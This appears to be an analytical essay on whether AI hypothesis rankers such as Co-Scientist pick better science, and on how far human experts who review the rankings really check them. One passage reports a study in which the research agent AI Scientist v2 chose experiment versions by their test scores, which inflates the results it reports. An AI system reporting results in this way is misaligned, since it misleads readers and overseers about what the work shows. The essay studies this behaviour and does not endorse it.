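Agreement between different judge models is stronger evidence than one model agreeing with itself, though different models may share the same mistakes. In Han's study, when two inexpensive judges from different companies reached the same conclusion, it was more likely to match the human votes, but the improvement came from filtering out one particularly poor judge. The judges also disagreed with the human vote in the same contests far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Han points out that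 each contest had only one human vote, so some of those votes may have been wrong.

Comparing a judge with several experts on the same pairs would help to separate these explanations. *Ideation Arena* (2026) provides more than 6,000 pairs of research ideas with expert preferences, including ties, on five qualities. A developer could use it to test whether a judge that ranks ideas consistently also agrees with the experts. The experts' preferences are still forecasts, and only experiments can show whether the hypotheses they prefer are true or useful.

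## Checking whether the ranking picks better science

Experiments are expensive, so a laboratory can test only a few of the hypotheses that a ranker scores. Who made the choice depends partly on whether the rejected hypotheses were incorrect. If a scientist wants correct hypotheses, a ranker that discards only incorrect ones removes nothing she wanted. A ranker that is no better than guessing discards correct and incorrect hypotheses at the same rate. If it keeps 30 out of 1,000, it removes about 97% of the correct ones, and she never finds out what they were.

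Researchers have tested rankers against known answers, experts' opinions and the results of experiments. A ranker can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Co-Scientist's own tests

The Elo ratings that rose during Co-Scientist's runs came from its own judge, so they can't show whether the later hypotheses were better. Gottweis and colleagues therefore tested the system on GPQA diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They treated each question as a research goal, and the system's highest-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. Higher-rated answers were also right more often on average.

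The ratings contain some information about correctness, but the top-rated answers' 78.4% accuracy isn't enough to tell how much. If 75% of all the system's answers were right, for example, picking at random would have done nearly as well. Rewriting the winners may have helped a little. On 134 questions where a rewritten answer came first, it was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.9% for the best original answer, but that difference is within the margin of error.

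A test closer to real research used 200 examples from recent biology preprints, all newer than the model's training data. The system had to rediscover a hypothesis from each paper without seeing it. Gottweis and colleagues then measured how well the Reflection agent's review scores separated correct ideas from incorrect ones, using the AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct idea scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

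The ordinary full review had an AUC of 0.521. With 600 ideas, sampling error is at least 0.02, so this score is indistinguishable from guessing. The AUC rose to 0.597 when the reviewer also had guidance from the Meta-review agent, which summarises recurring criticisms. On the GPQA questions, the same guidance made almost no difference (0.629 without it, 0.634 with it).

To see what these numbers mean for a short list, suppose ten out of 100 hypotheses are correct and a ranker keeps the ten with the highest scores. Suppose also that the scores of correct and incorrect hypotheses follow normal distributions with the same spread. The last column gives the weighted count of selection, assuming the scientist would have chosen one of the correct hypotheses from the full 100.

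| AUC | Correct hypotheses kept | Correct hypotheses discarded | Weighted bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.521 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.597 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.597, the short list contains about 60% more correct hypotheses than a random list would, which is useful if each experiment takes months. But the ranker still discards more than eight of the ten hypotheses the scientist would have wanted.

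Co-Scientist's actual ranking may be better than this. The comparison covered only ideas that had received both kinds of review, and the system reserves the guided review for promising ideas, which are harder to tell apart. An idea that was true but didn't match the paper's hypothesis presumably counted as incorrect. Also, the tournament judge uses the text of the reviews, not their scores.

Gottweis and colleagues also asked the experts behind 11 research goals to rank the outputs of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. But four equally good systems would each average about 2.5, and with only 11 goals, a difference of 0.14 could easily be luck. Gottweis and colleagues say that reliable conclusions need further studies.

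### Recognising hypotheses that scientists value

*Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* tested language models on 1,323 published papers from 12 disciplines. For each paper, the models received the background, the research question and 16 hypotheses. One was the paper's own, and the other 15 were plausible but incorrect alternatives.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had to name the five most plausible hypotheses. It put the paper's hypothesis first 16.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing, and included it among the five 41.7% of the time, compared with 31%. In more than half of the cases, a scientist who saw only those five would have missed the hypothesis the researchers pursued.

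The study also tried a method that doesn't ask the model for an opinion. Language models assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). One can therefore give a model the background and the question, followed by a hypothesis with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and calculate how surprising the model finds the hypothesis on average:

$$S = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid \text{background, question}, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

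The hypothesis with the lowest $S$ ranks first. On average, seven open models with 1 to 20 billion parameters ranked the paper's hypothesis first 33.1% of the time, twice as often as GPT-5, and in the top five 62.1% of the time. A variant that uses the model's raw token scores, before the model converts them to probabilities, did about as well on average, but its results ranged from 13.5% for one model to 53.1% for the smallest.

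A model may therefore contain more information about which hypothesis is plausible than its answers show. However, experts wrote the real hypotheses, which may read better than the alternatives, and well-written text also gets a low $S$. Choosing the least surprising hypothesis also seems a risky way to look for surprising discoveries. The comparison put GPT-5 at a disadvantage as well, because it had to consider all 16 hypotheses at once, whereas Co-Scientist and Robin compare two at a time.

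One result understates how well GPT-5 ranked hypotheses. According to the study, GPT-5 ranked the paper's hypothesis above a given alternative only 37.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing, but this figure counts the hypothesis as last whenever GPT-5 left it out of the top five. If we assume it would instead have placed halfway down the remaining 11 on average, the figure is about 57%. That is fairly close to Co-Scientist's AUC of 0.597, although the two tests are quite different.

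A ranking can also be compared with the scientist's own preferences, which are arguably the right standard for deciding whether the ranker took a choice away from her. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science and had 26 AI models and research systems propose hypotheses for the problems behind them. The models didn't see the papers' own hypotheses. Authors then rated five proposals based on their own paper for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how willing they would be to adopt them. The study received 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

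These scientists knew the problems well because they had just worked on them. Three AI judges, all based on models from 2025, used the same rating instructions but agreed only weakly with the scientists. The correlation was at most 0.35 for any quality, so the judges' scores accounted for no more than 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The judges rated most proposals somewhat above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores made little difference. When a scientist had rated one proposal above another, the judge with web search agreed 55% of the time on probability, 43% on novelty and 41% on feasibility.

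Training on scientists' ratings worked better. Bao and colleagues trained a reward model, which predicts people's preferences. In biology it agreed with the scientists on 69% of pairs for novelty, 67% for probability and 62% for feasibility. As a rough comparison, two people reviewing the same conference submissions agreed about which of two was better 61% of the time. So a ranker can learn a fair amount about what scientists want, given enough of their ratings.

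But scientists may prefer the wrong proposals. In the survey, authors rated a proposal as more probable, and were more willing to adopt it, the more it resembled their own hypothesis. They might have been favouring their own ideas, or their hypotheses might have been right. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn the preference in either case.

Even a perfect ranker can't pick a hypothesis that nobody proposed. Bao and colleagues found that every model proposed null hypotheses, which predict no effect or no difference, less often than the human authors did, and even the humans proposed few. They think the models learned this from a literature with few negative results. If a biologist suspects that a popular drug target has nothing to do with a disease, she will probably have to add that hypothesis to the tournament herself.

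### Predicting which ideas will work

Expert opinions of an untested idea are only forecasts. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how accurate these forecasts are. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea, within the researcher's preferred topics, for a new way to prompt language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Reviewers had already scored the ideas before the researchers tried them. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper on the results. New reviewers then scored the papers without knowing whether a human or the AI system had come up with the idea.

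| Source of idea | Average overall score before (out of 10) | Average overall score after | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.4 | 3.4 | −0.09 |
| Human | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.16 |

The AI ideas scored higher at first but lower at the end, although the final difference could be due to chance. The correlations matter more for deciding what to test. A laboratory that had used the first scores to choose ideas would have done about as well by choosing at random. With so few ideas, however, the study could easily have missed a real correlation of 0.3, and disagreement between reviewers would also have pushed the correlations towards zero.

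Si and colleagues found that the first reviewers often assumed the method would work. One wrote that an idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. The later reviewers, who could see the results, also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. The AI system sometimes proposed studies too expensive to carry out, such as having native speakers rate large numbers of answers. The researchers used automatic ratings instead, but leaving out the six affected ideas didn't change the conclusions.

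The first reviewers were people, so these results are a warning about human selectors as well as AI rankers. The oncologists who chose the leukaemia drugs also judged proposals on paper, but drug research differs greatly from prompting, and their forecasts may have been better.

Language models can improve at such forecasts by learning from past results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from AI papers that had tested both on the same benchmarks, then had models predict which idea had done better on more of them. GPT-4.1 was right on about 52% of the 1,585 test pairs. They describe this as no better than guessing, but they counted an answer as wrong if it changed when they swapped the order of the ideas, so some of the errors came from inconsistency. The same model was right 77% of the time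 after it was trained on 6,000 older pairs and given a tool for searching the literature.

Wen and colleagues also compared the trained system with human experts on 45 pairs of ideas about language processing. The system was right on 29 of them, while a majority vote of five experts was right on 22. A difference of seven pairs isn't much evidence, and the experts spent an average of only nine minutes on each pair. But if the result holds up, a good ranker will discard some ideas that a scientist would have picked, and it will be right more often than she would, so the research would improve but she would have less control over it.

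The system did almost as well with unpublished ideas it couldn't have read about, picking the winner 63.6% of the time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small trained models can match or beat the leading general models at this sort of prediction. It doesn't test how well these models would choose a short list. Both studies concern AI research, where thousands of papers compare methods on the same benchmarks. Training a ranker this way would be harder in biology, partly because failed experiments often go unpublished. Gottweis and colleagues list the lack of access to negative results among Co-Scientist's limitations.

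### Laboratory successes without a comparison

Researchers can check whether a ranking works by testing some of the rejected hypotheses in the laboratory alongside the selected ones. Gottweis and colleagues don't report any such test.

In a study published in *Advanced Science* in 2025, Guan and colleagues looked for new ways to treat liver fibrosis, a severe scarring of the liver. Co-Scientist proposed targets among the proteins that control which genes are active, and experts selected three top-ranked ones. The team then tested drugs against these targets on organoids, small pieces of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory. Drugs against two of the three targets reduced fibrosis without harming the cells. One of these drugs was vorinostat, which doctors already use to treat a type of cancer.

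Judging the two successes out of three requires knowing how often other reasonable targets would have worked. Three random picks would include at least two successes 50% of the time if half of those targets would have worked, but only about 10% of the time if a fifth would have. Targets that experts had chosen without the system would make a good comparison, but Gottweis and colleagues' summary of the study includes no results for such targets.

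The bacterial gene-transfer study is closer to a test of the ranking, because the scientists already knew the answer and hadn't published it. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London studies pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. These pieces form their own virus-like shells, and the group wanted to know how the same pieces had got into many different species. The group's experiments showed that the shells use tails from different phages (viruses that infect bacteria), and a new tail can let the DNA enter a new species. Co-Scientist proposed the same explanation within two days and ranked it first. Penadés and colleagues published the comparison in *Cell* in 2025.

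There is some dispute about how much of the answer was already in the literature. Penadés's group had published a paper in 2023 showing that these pieces of DNA spread by taking phage tails. Co-Scientist still had to connect this with the range of species, but the paper was a strong hint that would have made the right hypothesis easier to write and the judge more likely to rate it as plausible. The test also covered only one question. Repeating it with several dozen unpublished findings, and recording where the right answer came in each ranking, would give much better evidence of how well the ranker works.

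### Why the winner looks better than it is

Even if a ranker is fairly accurate, its top candidate is usually worse than its score suggests. James Smith and Robert Winkler described this problem in 2006 and named it the optimizer's curse. Every score contains some error. The errors may cancel out over all the candidates, but the top candidate probably ranks first partly because its error raised its score.

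Suppose that the true merit of the candidates follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is the candidate's merit plus a random error with the same distribution. Half of the variation in scores is then error, so a candidate's expected merit is half its score. If $m_n$ is the average of the highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the winner has on average

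$$\text{score} = \sqrt{2}\,m_n, \qquad \text{merit} = \frac{m_n}{\sqrt{2}}$$

| Candidates ranked | Winner's score | Winner's merit | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Ranking more candidates still finds better ones, but the winner's score overstates its merit by a growing amount. Suppose a scientist knows from pilot experiments that one of her own ideas has a merit of 3. If she takes the scores at face value, she might drop it for the winner from 1,000 candidates, which has a score of 4.58, without anyone overruling her. Her idea is probably better, because the winner's expected merit is only 2.29.

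Smith and Winkler move each score towards the average, with more uncertain scores moving further, which can change the order. A hypothesis with a score of 3 and an error variance of 1 has an expected merit of $3/(1+1) = 1.5$, while one with a score of 4 and an error variance of 3 has an expected merit of only $4/(1+3) = 1$. Without the correction, too many of the top places go to hypotheses with uncertain scores. Rerunning the judge won't remove errors that it makes consistently.

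The curse doesn't explain why Co-Scientist's best ratings rose during its runs, because Gottweis and colleagues compared groups of equal size.

Experimental results can mislead in the same way if a system runs several experiments and chooses which to report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested this on AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, two open-source systems that can take machine-learning research from idea to finished paper. Machine-learning researchers are supposed to use validation data to choose between versions of a method, then measure the chosen version once on a separate test set. If they instead choose the version with the best test score, that score will probably be too high.

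Luo and colleagues took five versions of an experiment from each of 20 research projects. At first, the versions that did best on the training and validation data also did best on the test data. AI Scientist v2 chose the best version in 82% of 200 trials and never chose the worst. Luo and colleagues then reversed only the test scores, so that the version with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. AI Scientist v2 now chose that version 49% of the time. Agent Laboratory chose it 10% of the time, up from 1% before the reversal.

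Readers of the finished paper would struggle to notice this kind of selection. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for it, the model was right 53.5% of the time with only the paper, and 70% of the time when it also had the system's logs and code.

Some of the systems' choices had little to do with science. In another test, Agent Laboratory had to choose four of 20 datasets for its experiments. In 82% of the runs where it made a choice, it picked the first four on the list, however the list was ordered.

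### When a computer can check the answer

Mathematics can avoid many of these problems because a computer can check a proof. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and, in October 2026, released 722 manuscripts the model had written. DeBardeleben reports that the manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results and that an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Many of the proofs have versions in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step.

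A proof checker is effectively a filter with an AUC of 1. It separates valid proofs from invalid ones regardless of how strange or persuasive the argument looks. If ten out of 1,000 candidate proofs are valid, the checker performs 6.6 bits of selection on the plain count, but almost none on the weighted count for a mathematician who wants a valid proof. She does lose the invalid proofs that contain a good idea. Someone also has to confirm that the formal version of the theorem matches the original problem, since the program checks only the version it receives.

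Some mathematical problems also have an exact score. The degree–diameter problem is to find the largest network in which each point has at most a given number of links and any two points are within a given number of steps of each other. A program can check that a network meets both conditions and count its points. The score has no error, so the optimizer's curse doesn't apply. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records for this problem from 1 January to 7 October 2026, covering 80 of the 126 versions that researchers track.

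Nothing comparable exists for a hypothesis about a drug. Testing it takes laboratory time, and even a clear result in cultured cells may not hold for patients.

Mathematicians also can't use a proof checker to determine which theorems are worth their attention. Somebody chose the 4,000 problems, and mathematicians now have to decide which of the 372 groups of results to read first. DeBardeleben expects reviewing such results and absorbing them into mathematics to become the bottleneck. If mathematicians use an AI ranker to decide what to read, they will have the same difficulty as the oncologists, because no program can check whether the ranker put the most important theorems at the top.

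## Measuring what the human selector changes

For drugs, the scientist who reads the short list is responsible for checking the ranking. She may approve it unchanged, change part of it, or reorder it completely. Published accounts usually report that experts made the selection, but not how much their choices differed from those the ranker would have made alone.

### Three measurements

The easiest measure is how often the selector departs from the ranker's order. If she picks five drugs from thirty, each pick outside the ranker's top five counts as a departure. Someone who ignored the ranking would share three or more drugs with the top five only about 2% of the time. Robin's team tested the top five, so it made no departures. For the leukaemia trial, Gottweis and colleagues name the oncologists' five drugs but don't give their ranks, so the number of departures could be anywhere from zero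 to five.

A scientist who rarely departs from the ranking may have followed it, or she may have read the proposals and come to the same view. A blind test can distinguish the two. One group of scientists gets the thirty drugs in the ranker's order, with scores, and another gets the same drugs shuffled and without scores. Suppose the scientists who see the ranking pick 3.5 of the ranker's top five on average, and the others pick 2. Then seeing the ranking and scores accounts for 1.5 of the five picks. If the number of top-five drugs picked typically varies by about one from scientist to scientist, ten people in each group would be enough to detect the difference.

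The test is harder to run on one scientist, because she may remember the drugs when she sees them again. Her choices may also vary for no particular reason. Robin's experts repeated only 61% of their choices.

Neither measurement shows whether her changes improve the research. To find out, the laboratory has to test both her picks and the ranker's top few. Drugs on both lists can't favour either side, so the comparison depends on the drugs that are on only one list. If 60% of the drugs only she picked would work and 40% of those only the ranker picked would, a study needs about 97 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 20% of the ranker's would work, about 23 of each is enough.

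*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) applies the same logic to two automatic judges. To find out which judge is closer to human taste, the study had people rank outputs only from tasks on which the judges disagreed, because agreement "carries no information" about that question.

### One researcher ranks the ideas again

The closest direct evidence is two years old and uses an old model. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas for new ways to prompt language models on each of seven topics. Removing near-copies left about 200 ideas per topic. The same model then ranked these in a five-round tournament that paired ideas with similar win records.

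One set contained the 49 top-ranked ideas. The paper's first author chose a second set of 49 from everything the system had generated, whereas the oncologists were restricted to a short list. The two sets shared 17 ideas. Two unrelated selections would have shared about two, so the overlap was well above chance, but most of the researcher's choices were not among the top-ranked ideas.

This makes it possible to estimate the weighted count of selection from real choices. Keeping only the ranker's 49 ideas would have retained 17 of the researcher's 49 picks, or 35%, which corresponds to 1.5 bits of selection. The plain count, from about 1,400 ideas to 49, is 4.8 bits. So about two-thirds of the ranker's apparent selection, measured in bits, came from removing ideas that this researcher didn't want either.

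Other researchers then reviewed both sets, along with 49 ideas from human experts, without knowing where each idea came from. They scored every idea from 1 to 10.

| Set of 49 ideas | Novelty | Excitement | Feasibility | Expected effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, chosen by the ranker | 5.64 | 5.19 | 6.34 | 5.47 | 4.85 |
| AI ideas, chosen by the researcher | 5.81 | 5.46 | 6.44 | 5.55 | 5.34 |
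| Human ideas | 4.84 | 4.55 | 6.61 | 5.13 | 4.68 |

The researcher's set scored higher than the ranker's on every measure, and 0.49 points higher overall. The overall gap understates the difference between the two selectors because both averages include the 17 ideas they both chose. The ideas only the researcher chose scored about three-quarters of a point higher than those only the ranker chose. A rough calculation suggests that a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in forty.

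This is decent evidence that a human selector can improve on a ranker, but it has two weaknesses. The selector had helped run the study and presumably knew what the reviewers would look for. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When Si and colleagues split them in half and asked whether an idea belonged in the top or bottom quarter, the halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The ranker agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time.

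A better score for an untested idea may also mean little. In the follow-up, where researchers carried out the ideas, Si and colleagues treated the AI ideas as a single group, so the comparison doesn't show whether the human-selected ones worked better. For AI ideas, excitement scores before the experiments were moderately negatively correlated with those afterwards. The human selector's lead over the ranker on excitement could therefore have disappeared once the ideas were carried out.

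The follow-up paid \$20 an hour plus a \$600 bonus, which came to about \$2,700 per idea. At that rate, testing 97 disputed ideas from each selector would cost more than \$500,000, not counting computing or reviewing.

In their more recent survey, Bao and colleagues also analysed what made scientists willing to adopt an AI hypothesis. A hypothesis's probability of being true mattered more than twice as much as its novelty or feasibility. Biologists and medical researchers were the most cautious, perhaps because they lose more when an experiment fails. Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to adopt the AI's hypotheses, although they didn't rate them as worse.

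So replacing a professor with a postdoc could change what a laboratory tests even if the two agree about the quality of every proposal. Human selectors might also make a short list that already favors cautious proposals even more cautious. But the scientists in the survey only stated their preferences, and they might choose differently with a laboratory budget to spend.

### Why agreement isn't enough

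Suppose an oncologist picks four of the ranker's top five drugs. To judge whether the ranking influenced her, we need to estimate how many of those five she would have picked without seeing it. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares AI judges' scores for research proposals with the average scores of human panels, and the highest rank correlation for any AI judge is 0.46. If the oncologist's own ranking of the thirty drugs had that correlation with the ranker's, their top fives would have about 1.9 drugs in common, so picking four would suggest that the ranking had influenced her.

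But the human selector and the ranker may have drawn the same conclusions from the same clinical trials. If the correlation were 0.9, they would share about 3.7, so sharing four would be unremarkable. The laboratory's record would be the same in both cases.

The blind test supplies the missing number. Let $a$ be the share of choices on which people agree with the AI when they can't see its advice, and $A$ the share when they can. The advice has then removed a fraction

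$$d = \frac{A - a}{1 - a}$$

of the disagreements. (This is a net figure, since advice can also put people off.) An agreement rate of 80% could come from people who would have agreed 80% of the time anyway, so that $d = 0$. It could also come from people who would have agreed 50% of the time and gave way in 60% of the remaining cases.

Even a high $d$ doesn't prove that people accepted the advice without thinking, because it may have contained something true that they had missed. One way to check is to include some advice known to be wrong. If people follow it as readily as good advice, they probably aren't evaluating it.

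### Screening with AI advice

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on early-stage innovations that measured both $a$ and $A$. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, and chose 48 of the 531 entries to a challenge on fair access to health care. GPT-4 assessed each of the 48 against five criteria and recommended passing 20 and failing 28.

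The screeners were 72 experts from MIT Solve's staff and reviewers, and 156 others, mostly business students. Each worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI advice, an AI recommendation alone, or an AI recommendation with written reasons. A timer limited them to two and a half minutes per entry.

| Advice shown | Agreement with the AI | When it recommended a pass | When it recommended a fail | Disagreements removed ($d$) |
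|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 78% | 38% | – |
| Recommendation only | 73% | 88% | about 60% | 41% |
| Recommendation with reasons | 75% | 88% | about 65% | 46% |

When the screeners couldn't see GPT-4's advice, they agreed with it only slightly more often than a coin flip would. Without this blind condition, the 75% agreement when they could see it might have looked like evidence that GPT-4 shared their standards. Most of the increase in agreement came from the recommendation itself, and the written reasons added little overall.

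When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on subjective criteria, such as whether it was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they saw the reasons for it. The reasons made no significant difference for factual criteria, such as whether a prototype existed. Experts and non-experts responded in much the same way.

Following the advice may still have been right. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,002 decisions and reports that both kinds of advice led to better screening than no advice. Adding reasons increased agreement with the advice but did not improve the quality of screening.

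The newest version seems less favourable to written reasons. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes its conclusion that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without reasons. The reasons led screeners to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have kept. Overruling the AI when it is wrong is the most useful thing a human selector can do, and the reasons made screeners less likely to do it.

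This carries over to scientists fairly well in some respects. The entries were real, the experts were as easily influenced as the students, and judging whether a hypothesis is novel or plausible is more like applying the subjective criteria than the factual ones. But the screeners decided whether each entry should pass, whereas the oncologists chose a few drugs from a list the system had already recommended. The screeners also had less time and didn't have to spend their own budget on what they approved.

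### Advice that has nothing to do with merit

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington study, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 online participants four minutes to choose three of five job applicants. Two white and two non-white applicants had similarly good CVs, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers decided which group the simulated AI would favour, so its recommendations had no connection with quality.

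For high-status jobs, participants without AI advice chose mostly white applicants 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the white applicants and fell to 9% when it recommended only the non-white ones. When the AI's bias was milder, participants' choices closely matched its rates. The advice influenced even participants who called it poor. The analysis covered 1,526 decisions.

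Since the good applicants were about equally qualified, participants who followed the AI were deferring to it rather than independently agreeing with it. This was also the easiest case for deference, because following the AI spared them a hard choice without lowering the quality of the applicants they chose. An oncologist who strongly prefers one drug should be harder to influence. But many drugs near the cut-off on a short list may be about equally promising, and even a meaningless difference in rank could then determine which ones she tests.

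### When the person knows something the AI doesn't

The argument for a human selector depends heavily on the human knowing things that the ranker doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether people use such knowledge once they have seen an AI's reasoning. In the experiment, 752 online participants predicted whether a company would hire a candidate, saw a prediction from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and could then change their own. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct prediction.

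In the first 20 rounds, the participants and the AI both had the candidate's ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, the participants also saw a rating for personality, the most important of the three, and knew that the AI didn't have it. Some participants never saw the AI's reasoning, some saw a brief version, and some saw a long one.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement, same information | Agreement, extra information | Gain in accuracy from the extra information |
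|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

The reasoning made people somewhat less willing to rely on what only they knew, even though they had already committed to an answer. But the group that saw the long version still kept more than four-fifths of the gain. So scientists will probably still use their private knowledge most of the time after reading a persuasive rationale, at least when they know exactly what the AI is missing.

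An expert often won't hold to her own judgment when the AI argues otherwise. Her knowledge may be a vague feeling that a mechanism rarely works in patients, which is harder to defend against a page of fluent argument than against a number labelled "personality". Chen and colleagues suggest that experts might rely on the AI less because they are more confident in their own knowledge, or more because they are impressed by its use of their field's jargon.

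### Three hours for thirty drugs

In the leukaemia study, the experts spent less than an hour on the goal and then three hours reviewing and choosing proposals. If they covered all thirty, they averaged six minutes on each. Lane and colleagues' screeners had two and a half minutes per entry, while the reviewers in Si and colleagues' 2024 study took an average of 32 minutes per idea. At that pace, reviewing thirty proposals would take 16 hours.

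Six minutes may be plenty for a specialist who already knows the drug. It is long enough to read a proposal and notice an obvious problem, but probably too short to look up the papers it cites. If the drug is unfamiliar, most of what the oncologist knows about it would then come from the system's description.

That account can help. For KIRA6, one of the drugs in the second run, Co-Scientist's output included a review of the proposal's novelty. The review noted that researchers had already studied the drug's target in leukaemia, though not the drug itself, and rated the novelty as moderate. An expert can check a specific statement like that. However, the proposal reached the list because an LLM judge had already favoured its argument. If the judge favours the same kinds of argument that the oncologist finds persuasive, her review is less likely to catch the judge's mistakes.

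A displayed rank can also affect how she divides her time. If she starts at the top and gives the first ten proposals twelve minutes each, the other twenty get three minutes each. She might then prefer the first ten only because she understood them better. This could happen even if she didn't trust the ranking, and shuffling the list would reveal it.

Better rankers could make human review less careful. According to research described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an organisation has to pay people much more to keep checking an AI properly when it is almost always right, because checking takes effort and rarely finds a mistake. A scientist whose last twenty reviews changed nothing has a good reason to spend less time on the next one.

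### What experts bring to the list

Counting how often a human selector departs from the AI's ranking can seriously undervalue the selector. An oncologist may reject a drug because it would be too toxic for patients whose bone marrow is already failing, because her laboratory lacks the right cells or equipment, or because a colleague tried it and never published the result. A ranker that works from published papers can take account of the toxicity, but it has no information about the laboratory or the unpublished result unless someone includes it in the goal.

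The ranking also seems to have covered only part of what the leukaemia experts wanted. Besides preferring drugs that act on several pathways, they looked for evidence about how each drug might act in the bone marrow or overcome resistance to treatment. Gottweis and colleagues describe this as "meticulous expert oversight", and the results are consistent with that description.

A one-sentence explanation for each of the 25 rejected drugs would have made the experts' contribution much clearer. They evidently didn't automatically reject toxic drugs, because the five they chose included cerivastatin, which Bayer withdrew in 2001 after it caused fatal muscle damage in some patients. Including it may have been sensible for an experiment on cells, where a toxic drug can still reveal a useful mechanism.

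The selector also decides how the testing budget is spent. Generating another thirty proposals costs little, but each laboratory test takes staff time and materials. If she replaces one of the ranker's five drugs, she redirects a fifth of that budget. She can also reject all thirty proposals, which no ranker in these systems can do. On this view, 2.6 bits understates the importance of the final choice, because it is the first choice that commits the laboratory's resources.

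Sometimes the human selector should agree with the ranker. If it has correctly identified the five best drugs, a good selector will pick the same five, and changing one to show her independence would make the research worse. Bare recommendations improved the decisions of the screeners in Lane and colleagues' study, so people who give some weight to an AI's advice aren't necessarily failing at their job.

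The blind test is fair to a selector who chose the ranker's top five drugs. If oncologists who can't see the ranking choose the same five from the shuffled list of thirty, it is reasonable to call those five the experts' choice.

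## Changing the pipeline so that the human choice counts

If a blind test shows that the experts mostly follow the ranking, asking them to think more independently probably won't change much. Developers can instead change which candidates the experts see, and when. Most of these changes take more of the experts' time, which we can estimate from the leukaemia team's pace of about six minutes per proposal.

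### Showing more candidates

The simplest change is a longer short list. At six minutes each, 30 candidates take three hours to read. In the leukaemia study, 1,778 drug-cancer pairs across 34 cancers scored at least 4 in the reviews, and reading them all would take about 178 hours. By the earlier estimates, between 52 and 296 of those pairs concerned leukaemia, which would take 5 to 30 hours. At the low end, the oncologists could have read every high-scoring leukaemia candidate in about two extra hours.

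Longer lists bring diminishing returns. In the earlier model with two unrelated qualities, reading 40 of the 1,000 candidates instead of 10 takes the scientist three more hours and improves her pick by 0.62 standard deviations. Reading 100 takes another six hours and adds 0.35. Reading the remaining 900 would take another 90 hours and add 0.73.

She may also read less carefully as the list grows. If she has three hours however long the list is, 60 candidates get three minutes each, and she might rely more on the displayed ranks. In *HALO*, Jeon, Chang and colleagues (2025) interviewed medicinal chemists who use AI to design molecules. One described evaluating hundreds of AI-generated variants one by one as "overwhelming".

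### Filling the list from different clusters

A list can offer more choice without getting longer if it contains different kinds of hypothesis. The system could show the best two from each of five clusters of similar hypotheses, instead of the ten with the highest scores. The scientist would then choose between kinds of hypothesis as well as between individual ones. Co-Scientist already maps which hypotheses resemble each other, so this would need little extra computing.

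If 1,000 candidates form five clusters of equal size and quality, the best two from each cluster have an average quality score of 2.57 from the ranker, compared with 2.65 for the top ten overall. That is a small loss in exchange for protection against a biased judge. Suppose half the candidates are cautious and half bold, and the judge gives cautious ones the half-standard-deviation bonus from the earlier example. The top ten will then contain about eight cautious candidates and two bold ones, while giving each group the same number of places would select five of each. If the bold ideas really are worse, though, equal places will waste some of the scientist's time.

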